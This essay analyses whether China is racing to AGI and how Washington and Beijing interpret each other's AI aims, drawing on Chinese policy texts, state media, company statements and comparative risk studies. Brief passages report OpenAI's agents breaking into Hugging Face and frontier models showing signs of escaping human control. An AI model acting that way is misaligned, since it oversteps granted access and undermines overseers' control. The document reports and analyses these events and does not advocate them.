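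In October 2026 the State Council told provinces how to keep the AI+ plan from destroying too many jobs. Officials were to put AI first into dangerous jobs and those short of workers, take a "steady and cautious" approach in labour-intensive industries, and assess the risk to jobs before approving disruptive projects, according to *Closing in on Mythos 5* by Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI. This concern about layoffs is some evidence that the government isn't hurrying towards a technology that could do most people's work, but the instructions cover the use of AI and include no request for laboratories to slow down.

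Articles in the Party press show the same mixture of ambition and restraint. In their People's Daily article *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*, Chen Bailiang and Li Minrong (2026) urge China to seize the commanding heights of frontier AI, arguing that the field is winner-take-all and that a country that moves slowly may lose the initiative. They also want the market to decide which technical routes companies take, a decision the state would make in a crash programme.

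In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, written for Hongqi Wengao, another Party journal, Yang Jianlei (2026) takes a position further from any AGI race. He writes that AI should be a tool that extends human abilities, and that people don't really want a separate kind of mind. He sees competition shifting from the size of models to their practical use, where he thinks China is strong, and he wants China to stop depending on the West's method of piling up computing power. But he admits that China still depends on others for the best training chips. That shortage may have produced the preference for applications, in which case the preference might not last once the shortage ends.

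These documents fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China. He calls the AGI race a "misleading narrative" and contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Kyle Chan's analysis for Brookings, which describes several AI races, supports a similar view. Both are persuasive about what Beijing emphasises, but a government can emphasise adoption and still want AGI. The strongest opposing argument starts from that possibility.

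### The case that Beijing wants AGI

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an October 2025 Jamestown Foundation analysis of Chinese plans and speeches, treats adoption and frontier research as parts of one strategy. In this account, adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while research could lead to an AGI that China controls.

Parts of the Chinese state have been paying for AGI research for years, and the best evidence of the state's interest in AGI comes from cities and research institutes. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", partly through robots and systems modelled on the brain. It also promised to pool computing power and fund research on large models.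 The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and Shanghai began its own AGI programme in April 2025.

The evidence about national leaders is weaker, and much of it depends on how one translates the Chinese.

| Chinese phrase | Source | Jamestown's reading | Narrower reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 通用人工智能 | The 2017 plan and many local programmes | AGI | General-purpose AI |
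| 通用大模型 | Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | AGI at the core of industrial strategy | Large models for general use |
| 智能体 | AI+ plan, August 2025 | Applied AGI | Software agents |
| 占领先机 | Xi Jinping, April 2025 | "Seize the decisive opportunity" | Get in early |

The first phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but 通用 also means "general-purpose", and local officials seem to use it in that sense too. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui hosted competitions for applying 通用人工智能. AGI did not exist then, so the competitors were presumably working with general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots. Jamestown quotes the phrase from the 2017 plan as proof that AGI was a research target, but then describes the policy of 2017 and 2018 as stopping short of naming AGI, and both statements can be true only if the phrase has more than one meaning.

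The second phrase is a clearer case. The ministry told its officials to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries, so "general" here describes a model that can serve many industries. Such models are already on sale.

Xi's words to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, also sound more dramatic in translation. 先机 means an early opening or the initiative, and nothing in the Chinese corresponds to the English "decisive". An American reader who knows the idea of a decisive strategic advantage might mistakenly think Xi was referring to it. Jamestown describes the speech as a tacit endorsement of AGI because Xi spoke of "new-generation AI" and the 2017 plan had included general AI under that heading. This is possible, but it relies heavily on a technical phrase from an eight-year-old plan.

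None of the Chinese phrases that Jamestown quotes from the AI+ plan contains the term for AGI. Jamestown says the plan sets AGI-linked targets for 2027 and 2030, but the figures for those years in the Vedomosti column are adoption rates.

### What Chinese laboratories want

Company leaders are much more direct. Jamestown quotes Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, as saying in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Two months later, according to the Vedomosti column, Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in Wuzhen that the measure of the AI revolution's success would be whether it replaced most jobs. He expected this to shake society to its foundations, and he wanted AI companies to warn people which jobs would go first.

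In 2026 the discussion turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with less and less human help. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, June 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report that sets out a five-stage path to recursive self-improvement, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that the Chinese company Zhipu is aiming for a "fully self-training" model next, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but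 don't yet think the same way about superintelligence. Wu's remark is an exception, at least in words.

Jamestown treats statements like Wu's as evidence of what the Party-state believes. But a chief executive may promise superintelligence to attract investors and engineers, and American executives made the same promises for years while their government had no crash programme. The inference is somewhat stronger for China, because the Party has more control over its companies and could tell Alibaba to drop the goal. It has not done so, which shows that it tolerates the goal, but it might either welcome the goal or regard it as marketing.

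Company goals still matter for American policy. If a Chinese laboratory reached AGI without state help, the state would probably take a close interest immediately. An American official who cares only about whether China will have AGI can therefore worry about Alibaba's plans without believing in a state programme. But it would be a mistake to cite those plans as proof that Beijing had ordered them.

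### Chips, money and the national computing network

A crash programme should also show up in what the state does. In 2024 the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese technology would overtake the West's, reported no interest in an AI arms race after meeting investors, researchers and officials in China. The writer Gwern, in a summary reprinted by Obsolete, wrote that there was "no Chinese Manhattan Project" and that nobody would risk a billion dollars on a single training run without clear support from the top. This second-hand account of one man's conversations is two years old. It is useful mainly because Hsu's previous views would have led him to expect the opposite.

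Qian's more recent figures suggest that Chinese laboratories still have far fewer resources than their American rivals. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian uses these figures to argue that Americans mistake China's ambitions for achievements, but the figures are also evidence about its intentions. China's shortage of advanced chips reveals little about what Beijing wants. Pay reveals more, because Beijing could multiply the salaries of a few thousand researchers without relying on foreign suppliers, and a state in a desperate hurry probably would. The gap in pay is therefore modest evidence against a crash programme, although it wouldn't reveal a secret laboratory with a separate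 payroll.

The most important evidence on the other side is China's plan for a national computing network. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for an integrated network linking computing centres across the country. That month Liu Yunjie, a leading Chinese network scientist, argued in the Party journal Qiushi that computing power is a matter of national security and that a shortage could constrain even national defence. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates the passage. Liu also reports tests in which computers 2,000 kilometres apart trained a model with 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single site.

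If that figure holds for the largest training runs, China could spread a superintelligence project over many ordinary data centres. Katzke and Futerman argue that satellites would easily spot such a project, but they concede that spreading it out in this way would weaken their argument. The network would also let the state direct a large share of the country's computing power to one purpose, if it chose to.

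But the network has an obvious civilian use, since China has computing centres in remote provinces, far from many of the companies that need them. And on the day Qiushi published Liu's article, Xi visited a computing hub in Inner Mongolia and warned against disorderly expansion. A leader who believed he was in a sprint to AGI would be unlikely to complain about too many data centres. Xi may only have meant that local governments were wasting money on badly planned ones, but a crash programme would accept a great deal of such waste.

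China's best models are also evidence against a secret state project. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, is free for anyone to download, and Chen and Gu (2026) present it as a national success in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, published in the state-run Global Times. The Chinese military has its own aims for AI, but existing kinds of AI can help with the one that Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council described to VOA, which was making decisions faster than an adversary.

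### The "intelligence explosion" article

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Qiushi published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), a warning about AI that surprised many people who follow Chinese policy. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during a 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion") AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, which could threaten human survival.

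Readers disagree about how much this means. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs also allows that some may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also dispute the translation, understanding 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst", which might mean only a period of rapid progress.

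The stronger translation fits the context better. The sentence is about AI acquiring its own goals, and earlier in the article Qing Yuan describes advanced agents that keep evolving on their own. A boom in new products wouldn't explain either. How much official weight the sentence carries is less clear. It ends a paragraph on cross-border risks, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan uses all of these to argue for international governance, praises the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has set up in Shanghai, and blames unnamed countries for export controls. A cynical reader could see the threat to human survival as one more argument for joining a Chinese-led body.

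The worry had appeared in official media before, which suggests that Qiushi wasn't simply preparing for the summit. In February 人民日报 (2026), the People's Daily, interviewed Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that it would be better to slow down a little on superintelligence than to rush into disaster. His interviewer, the commentator Peng Fei, said that some developed countries were flooring the accelerator. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published the same interview in English under the words "Better slow than sorry". In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Zhong Yan wrote on Qiushi's website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk, but also insisted that refusing to develop AI was never the answer.

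Early in November, Premier Li Qiang told the Wuzhen conference that AI was beginning to learn, decide and evolve by itself, and called for safeguards against loss of control, according to *李強提AI治理「反對數位鐵幕」* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. But in a commentary from the People's Daily the next day, *“乌镇时间”，为人工智能立心*, Zhang Taofu (2026) reassured readers that the AI "singularity" hadn't arrived and that people still had the initiative.

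The Qiushi article mainly suggests that the Party has noticed the possibility of AI beyond human control, so Aschenbrenner's phrase about the Party waking up to AGI now looks out of date. But the article is poor evidence of racing. Qing Yuan calls for neither a Chinese superintelligence nor a slowdown, and a government could publish such a warning because it was racing and wanted to slow its rivals, or because it was frightened. *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. An AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's, which gives Chinese leaders a reason of their own to fear it. The same concern could make them want a Chinese system to reach that level before an American one.

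### How accurate is the American belief?

| Claim | November 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China wants to lead in AI | Accurate | Accurate |
| China wants AGI | True of some state-funded institutes and local governments; unproven for national leaders | Also true of major companies; more plausible for national leaders, but still unproven |
| China is running a state crash programme to get AGI first | No good public evidence | No good public evidence, though the state is organising computing power on a national scale |

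Nobody seriously disputes the first claim, that China wants to lead in AI, since the Chinese government has announced it. On the second, that China is trying to build AGI, the hawks have a better case than their critics sometimes allow. Lovely was right that wanting to lead in AI isn't the same as trying to build AGI, but by 2024 the Beijing city government had been funding an institute for general AI for four years. Only the third claim, that China is sprinting to AGI, would justify a Manhattan Project, and the public record gives more reason to doubt it than to believe it. The adoption targets, the caution about jobs, the low pay in Chinese laboratories and Xi's complaint about disorderly expansion would each be a little surprising, though not impossible, if China were sprinting.

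Helberg's claim that "China is racing towards AGI" was therefore more misleading than false. It was defensible if it meant that some Chinese institutions were trying to build AGI. But Helberg was a commissioner recommending a Manhattan Project, so the claim suggested a national effort, and his own commission had offered no evidence of one.

Chinese aims seem to have changed since then, mostly in the companies. Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the goal ten months after the commission's report, and the talk of self-improving AI is more recent. National leaders now pay more attention to frontier AI and its dangers, although it is hard to tell whether their aims have changed or they have become more willing to discuss them. These changes have made "China wants AGI" more accurate than it was in 2024. Most of the evidence didn't exist when Helberg spoke, so it doesn't show that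 he knew something his critics didn't.

Further changes could make even the strongest claim true. The clearest sign would be a national document that set a date for AGI, but a state that wanted secrecy wouldn't publish one. Changes in behaviour would be harder to hide. Beijing might stop companies from releasing their best models, move scarce chips from several laboratories to one, or bring in leading researchers who then stop publishing. Any of these could have an innocent explanation, such as fear of theft or a shortage of chips. If all three happened within a few months, an American official would have good reason to raise the estimate sharply.

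## Chinese readings of American aims, and how far the two pictures match

Chinese officials most often say that the United States wants to contain China, meaning to hold back its AI industry, or that it wants lasting dominance over AI. They seldom say that it wants AI to be safe. A government could have all three aims, and a policy that serves one can look like evidence of another.

### What ministries and state media say

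In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing intellectual property from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that there was no evidence for this and urged the United States to stop its technological coercion (Zhou, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*, 2026). In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of maliciously "distilling" American models, or training a model on the answers of a more advanced one. China's Commerce Ministry answered that many AI companies use distillation and that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

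These replies came from ministries, so they are good evidence of the government's public position. They are weaker evidence of what ministers believe, because a government accused of theft has reason to question the accuser's motives whether or not it is guilty.

State media make the same charges at greater length. In March 2025, Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily (La Opinión, *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU*, 2026), ran the headline *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* adds a commercial motive. It cites a Wired report that a group linked to technology investors offered influencers about $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat, and concludes that "threat inflation" helps American companies obtain lighter regulation and export controls.

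Part of this has independent support. Transformer reports that the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". But officials can sincerely hold a fear that companies profit from, so the advertisement doesn't show that the fear is fake.

### What scholars say

Chinese scholars are usually more careful than state media. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that China "widely perceives" the American-led framework for AI as exclusive and believes that talk of security hides an intent to contain it. She presents this as China's perception without quite endorsing it. In the same passage, she writes that the United States sees Chinese AI as a systemic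 challenge, which seems to be an accurate description of the American view.

In June 2026 the Tsinghua centre published a collection of papers, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, argues that the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal of innovation and concentrates resources on ever better models. He says China treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy. He thinks each path has its own risks, and he doesn't describe the American one as a plot against China.

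Lu dates America's systematic groundwork for AGI to a 2016 Obama administration report. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, similarly traced Beijing's interest in AGI to the Chinese plan of 2017. Both analyses may have read too much about AGI into an old document because the analysts knew how important it later became.

Qi Haotian, another contributor, gives Washington credit for some restraint, citing a Pentagon directive that requires human judgement over the use of force and senior review of certain autonomous weapons. But he denies that the military competition is simply a security dilemma, because he thinks both countries want to use AI to change the balance in their favour, not merely to protect what they have.

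Other scholars are closer to the state media's view. According to a summary on China-US Focus, Zhang Monan, of a Beijing think tank with government ties, describes a "tech-political complex" of Silicon Valley's right wing and the Trump administration that is pushing for technological blockades against China. In an editorial translated in ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, editors at the journal Beijing Cultural Review blame runaway technology capital and contrast it with DeepSeek's open-source approach.

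### What censorship does to the evidence

None of these scholars speaks for the government, but they all work under its limits on speech. Those limits also apply to chatbots. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese standard for generative AI that counts content harming "the nation's image" among the main security risks. A scholar who thought Washington had good reason to fear Chinese AI would presumably find that view hard to publish.

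The published record may make Chinese opinion look more united than it is if scholars on one side publish less often. Suppose 60 of 100 scholars think the United States mainly wants containment and 40 think its safety concerns are sincere. If everyone in the first group publishes one article but only one in ten of the second does, readers will find 60 articles on one side and four on the other. The containment view will seem to have 94 per cent support instead of 60.

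Repetition is poor evidence for the same reason. A Global Times editorial reposted by Beijing Daily is still only one opinion. Departures from the official line are more informative because they carry some risk for the writer. Qi's remarks about Pentagon restraint are a mild example. State outlets also allow some variety. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Edemilson Paraná, 2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, argued that American restrictions and Chinese advances can feed each other even if neither side wants escalation. But that article and the Tsinghua papers appeared in English, and their writers or editors may have chosen a conciliatory tone for foreign readers.

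### How well the Chinese readings fit American conduct

The United States says openly that it wants to lead in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race "to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers*. The plan adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else will matter" if Beijing takes the lead, according to La Opinión. Chinese officials who say that Washington wants dominance are repeating its declared aim, but they are guessing when they say how long Washington means that dominance to last or what it would do with it.

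The claim that America wants to contain China differs from the claim that it wants to win a race, because containment means slowing China down. The main evidence for containment is American export controls on advanced chips. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the first Trump administration began the controls in 2020 and that the Biden administration expanded them four times. American officials have justified them mainly as keeping advanced computing from the Chinese military. But the country-wide rules of October 2022 also hold back Chinese hospitals and chatbot companies, so a Chinese official can reasonably call them containment, whatever the motive.

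Some American decisions fit that reading less well. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. He didn't include Nvidia's newest chips. A government that cared above all about holding China back would probably have refused the sales.

How far this should move a Chinese official depends on how surprising the sales would be if containment were the main aim. Suppose, with invented figures, that the official starts with an 80 per cent belief in containment. The official thinks a government bent on containment would allow such sales 20 per cent of the time, and one with other priorities, such as profit, 50 per cent of the time. The estimate should then fall to

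(0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.16 / 0.26 ≈ 62 per cent.

The official could dismiss even this evidence by deciding that the sales are meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. That could be true, but if both refusing and selling chips count as containment, the belief can't be tested.

Complaints from American hawks also count against the Chinese reading. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) fault the Trump administration for being too soft on China. They count two mentions of China in the AI Action Plan, neither about Beijing's political goals, and dismiss the 2026 National Defense Strategy's hope for a "decent peace" that China could accept. They would have less reason to complain if the administration were as fixed on containment as Global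 Times supposes.

Chinese doubts that safety motivates the United States are easier to understand. Vice President J. D. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes a milder view from Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who says the US government thinks AI is risky but puts competition first whenever China is involved.

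### Do the two pictures match?

The table summarizes how each government describes its own aims and the other's. It uses statements by government bodies and leaves out think tanks and newspapers. The American view of China combines the House committees' report mentioned earlier with the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, as described by People's Daily.

| | What the United States wants | What China wants |
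|---|---|---|
| According to the US government | To win the race and achieve "global dominance" | To overtake the United States by 2030 and make other countries depend on Chinese technology |
| According to the Chinese government | To coerce China and keep a monopoly | To lead the world by 2030 and develop AI openly for everyone's benefit |

The descriptions in each column agree about ambition. Washington says it wants to be first, and Beijing believes it. American intelligence agencies attribute to Beijing much the same goal that China set out in its 2017 plan. This agreement is weaker evidence of insight than it seems, because the American analysts had presumably read the plan.

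The two governments disagree about what the leading country would do to the others. Washington says American dominance brings prosperity and security to the United States and its allies, while Beijing sees it as a monopoly that keeps China down. Beijing presents its open models as a gift to poorer countries, but the House committees see them as a way to make those countries dependent. Lu notes that the American policies of July 2025 also promoted technology exports, so each government promotes its technology abroad and is suspicious when the other does the same.

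The two pictures differ most on AGI. Some American officials have claimed that China is racing towards it, while China's published plans stress adoption. Lu says that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept, which is true only if the Chinese term in the 2017 plan means general-purpose AI rather than AGI.

All four descriptions are public statements. If Beijing privately believed that Washington's motives were defensive, the table would look the same.

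### Two studies of shared fears

Researchers have compared American and Chinese documents more systematically, but they were looking for agreement about the dangers of AI, not for what each country thinks the other wants.

In 2024 Wasil and Durgin searched for public statements from China and the United States on extreme risks, such as AI that helps to make biological weapons or escapes human control. For China, they started with the usual term for AGI and took further keywords from the results, including "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritised statements by officials, senior academics and people likely to advise policymakers, and used a similar method for the United States. They found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, an intelligence explosion and loss of control. The Chinese statements also raised concerns about AI output that breaks the Party's restrictions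 on speech, which the American statements did not.

The study searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so it isn't surprising that it found some in both countries. It describes its search as neither systematic nor comprehensive. Of the seven Chinese statements on safety that it quotes, four come from scientists and three from a single set of technical requirements. Only one of those three is about AI that might deceive people or copy itself. The study is good evidence that influential Chinese scientists had these worries by 2024, but weaker evidence of the government's views.

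Siddiqui and colleagues used a larger and more varied set of 44 documents, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. They gathered these in April 2024, so the study describes an earlier period than its 2025 date suggests. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and sorted 430 quotations by type of risk and type of regulation. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

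| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias; unexplainable decisions; fragile systems; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on inputs; pilot schemes |

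The two sides agree most on problems that any customer would complain about and less on those that might threaten a country. Even where both mention a danger, they may understand it differently. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for information on hazardous chemicals as a form of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much AI would help someone build a weapon. One draft of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft omitted the reference.

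The American and Chinese quotations also come from different kinds of speaker. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 (85 per cent) come from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Only 82 of the 241 Chinese quotations (34 per cent) come from Party or state bodies, while 48 per cent come from companies. The study therefore comes close to comparing Biden's officials with Chinese technology companies. Even in China, companies and the state can differ. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, the developer Zhipu signed the companies' safety pledges, but China did not join the governments' statement.

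### Why shared fears don't settle intentions

Two governments can fear the same technology and still have hostile plans for it. For example, both may worry that AI will make hacking easier, yet each may want the best hacking tools for itself. Under cyber risks, Siddiqui and colleagues discuss an American order that bans certain investments because they could advance the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern". The officials who wrote it were most worried about AI-assisted hacking by countries like China.

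The same fear can also lead to opposite policies. A leader who thinks AI could escape human control might slow down, or might hurry so that their own country, which they consider more careful, develops advanced AI first. China and the United States both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, and the United States kept tightening its chip controls afterwards.

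Xiao, writing from the Chinese side, also thinks both countries understand the risks but don't trust each other to act with restraint, so each first asks whether a proposal would help the other. She adds that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust over time, while Chinese diplomats more often want trust before they will cooperate. She gives no examples to support this, and they would be useful because a government with something to hide could also cite a lack of trust to refuse inspections.

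Agreement about risks is still useful. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while remaining enemies. Each had to believe only that the other didn't want its own weapons to explode by accident, not that it was peaceful.

### How each side reads the other's restraint

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. He also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The next day, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", in the English wording of *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* (NDTV). In the Chinese text of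 the editorial, the editors describe a plan to choke off China's progress first, and only then to negotiate a joint slowdown from a stronger position. They conclude that the real purpose is to preserve Washington's monopoly.

The Foreign Ministry was more guarded. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance, and called for open and inclusive development. Neither that article nor Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* quotes him on whether AI should slow down. But Wang told CBS News that the Chinese government has rejected calls for a slowdown because it sees them as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

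Two months earlier, Dodge and Hochberg had made the reverse accusation. They argued that Beijing favours arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. They also argued that China, being behind, gains if everyone else slows down.

Both accusations have some basis in fact. Amodei openly proposed chip restrictions together with a slowdown, so this was not a hidden agenda. China is behind in advanced chips, and authoritarian states have broken arms treaties, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But Dodge and Hochberg's historical cases are Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union. Their evidence on China concerns trade agreements, industrial policy and cyber-espionage, not arms treaties. They also disclose that the AI model Claude wrote most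 of their section on the current state of AI, which describes China's governance proposals as a bid to set the rules.

A simple calculation shows why the same slowdown can look like a trap to both governments. Trump has put the American lead at about a year. Suppose both countries normally make 12 months' progress in a year and agree to go at half speed for one year.

| What happens during the year | American lead at the end |
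|---|---|
| No agreement, and both continue at full speed | 12 months |
| Both slow to half speed | 12 months |
| China cheats and continues at full speed | 6 months |
| The United States cheats and continues at full speed | 18 months |
| Both comply, but tighter chip controls cut China to a third of full speed | 14 months |

If both sides comply, neither gains. Dodge and Hochberg fear the outcome in the third row, in which cheating halves the American lead. Global Times fears the outcome in the last row, in which China keeps its promise but still falls further behind because of the chip controls, not the slowdown. In the Associated Press article that the Los Angeles Times carried, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute expressed Beijing's objection by asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power.

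Events in September 2026 fit neither theory well. If a slowdown were Washington's device for keeping its monopoly, Trump should have welcomed Amodei's essay, but he dismissed the calls to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". If Beijing wanted America to slow down so that China could catch up, it should have encouraged the idea. But when Trump wrote that China was the only one happy about the warnings, Chinese state media had already denounced Amodei's essay and the Foreign Ministry was complaining of fear-mongering.

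These failures weaken both theories without refuting them. Amodei had tied his slowdown to chip controls, so Beijing might have objected to the controls but welcomed a slowdown on other terms. Amodei also doesn't speak for the US government. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jang, 2026), published by a Fudan University institute in March 2026, described how Washington had told agencies to phase out Anthropic's products because the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Chinese readers could therefore have known that Anthropic and Washington had different aims, but the Global Times editors treated them as one.

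Some Americans have been just as suspicious of Chinese scientists. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Zeng Yi and another Chinese scholar to discuss the dangers of AI. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* linked the event to covert Chinese efforts to stir up opposition to American data centres. Capelouto's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (2026) quotes the head of a pro-technology advocacy group, who wrote that Beijing was trying to "talk us into handcuffing ourselves". Experts told Capelouto that Chinese propaganda was unlikely to be a meaningful driver of the backlash. Zeng had also told readers of the People's Daily that it would be better to slow down on superintelligence. There would have been little reason to print his warning in Chinese for the Party's own readers if it were only a trick to slow Americans down.

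A proposal is better evidence of a government's intentions when it would require that government to give something up. If Washington offered to relax chip controls in return for verified limits on training, for example, Beijing would find it harder to call the offer containment. Dodge and Hochberg would likewise find it harder to say that Beijing was preparing to cheat if it offered to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests an approach that depends less on trust, "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks from its own AI for its own security, whatever the other did.

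## Interviews and surveys: how American officials form their beliefs

American officials judging China's AI aims tend to start from intelligence assessments, company executives, think tanks, the press and colleagues rather than from Chinese documents. Researchers have studied several of these channels through interviews, surveys and congressional testimony. Their work helps show how much independent evidence the officials' beliefs are based on, though it can't settle whether those beliefs are true.

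### Intelligence assessments

According to the People's Daily article described earlier, US intelligence agencies said in their 2026 threat assessment that Beijing aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. This is different from claiming that Beijing is racing to AGI.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites the Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress, which found that Chinese frontier models were closing the gap with American ones, and a Stanford index in which the gap shrank by about four-fifths between 2023 and 2026. Both findings are about capability. For evidence about aims, it cites a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found a sustained interest in detecting American naval and space assets. This is a definite military aim, but much narrower than dominating the world through AGI.

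A published sentence about China's aims may also hide disagreement among American agencies. In 1960 each agency's forecast of Soviet missiles depended heavily on what it assumed the Soviet goal was, and outsiders could read the dissents only after declassification. If the agencies are similarly divided over Chinese AI, a public summary might not show it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters on background conversations with President Biden's top aides. The aides raised ethics, misinformation and job losses in public, but were "unusually blunt in private" that every move was meant to keep China from winning on AI. This suggests that their public talk of competition was sincere. But they were still speaking to journalists, and they were describing what they wanted to prevent, which doesn't show what they thought China was doing. An official can work hard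 to stop China from getting AGI first while thinking it fairly unlikely that China is trying.

### What companies told Washington

According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) used almost the same phrase for the programme it wanted America to start.

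Transformer gives many other examples of companies using China to argue for something they wanted. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In its 2025 comments on the planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds similar national-security arguments in other companies' comments, including Google's.

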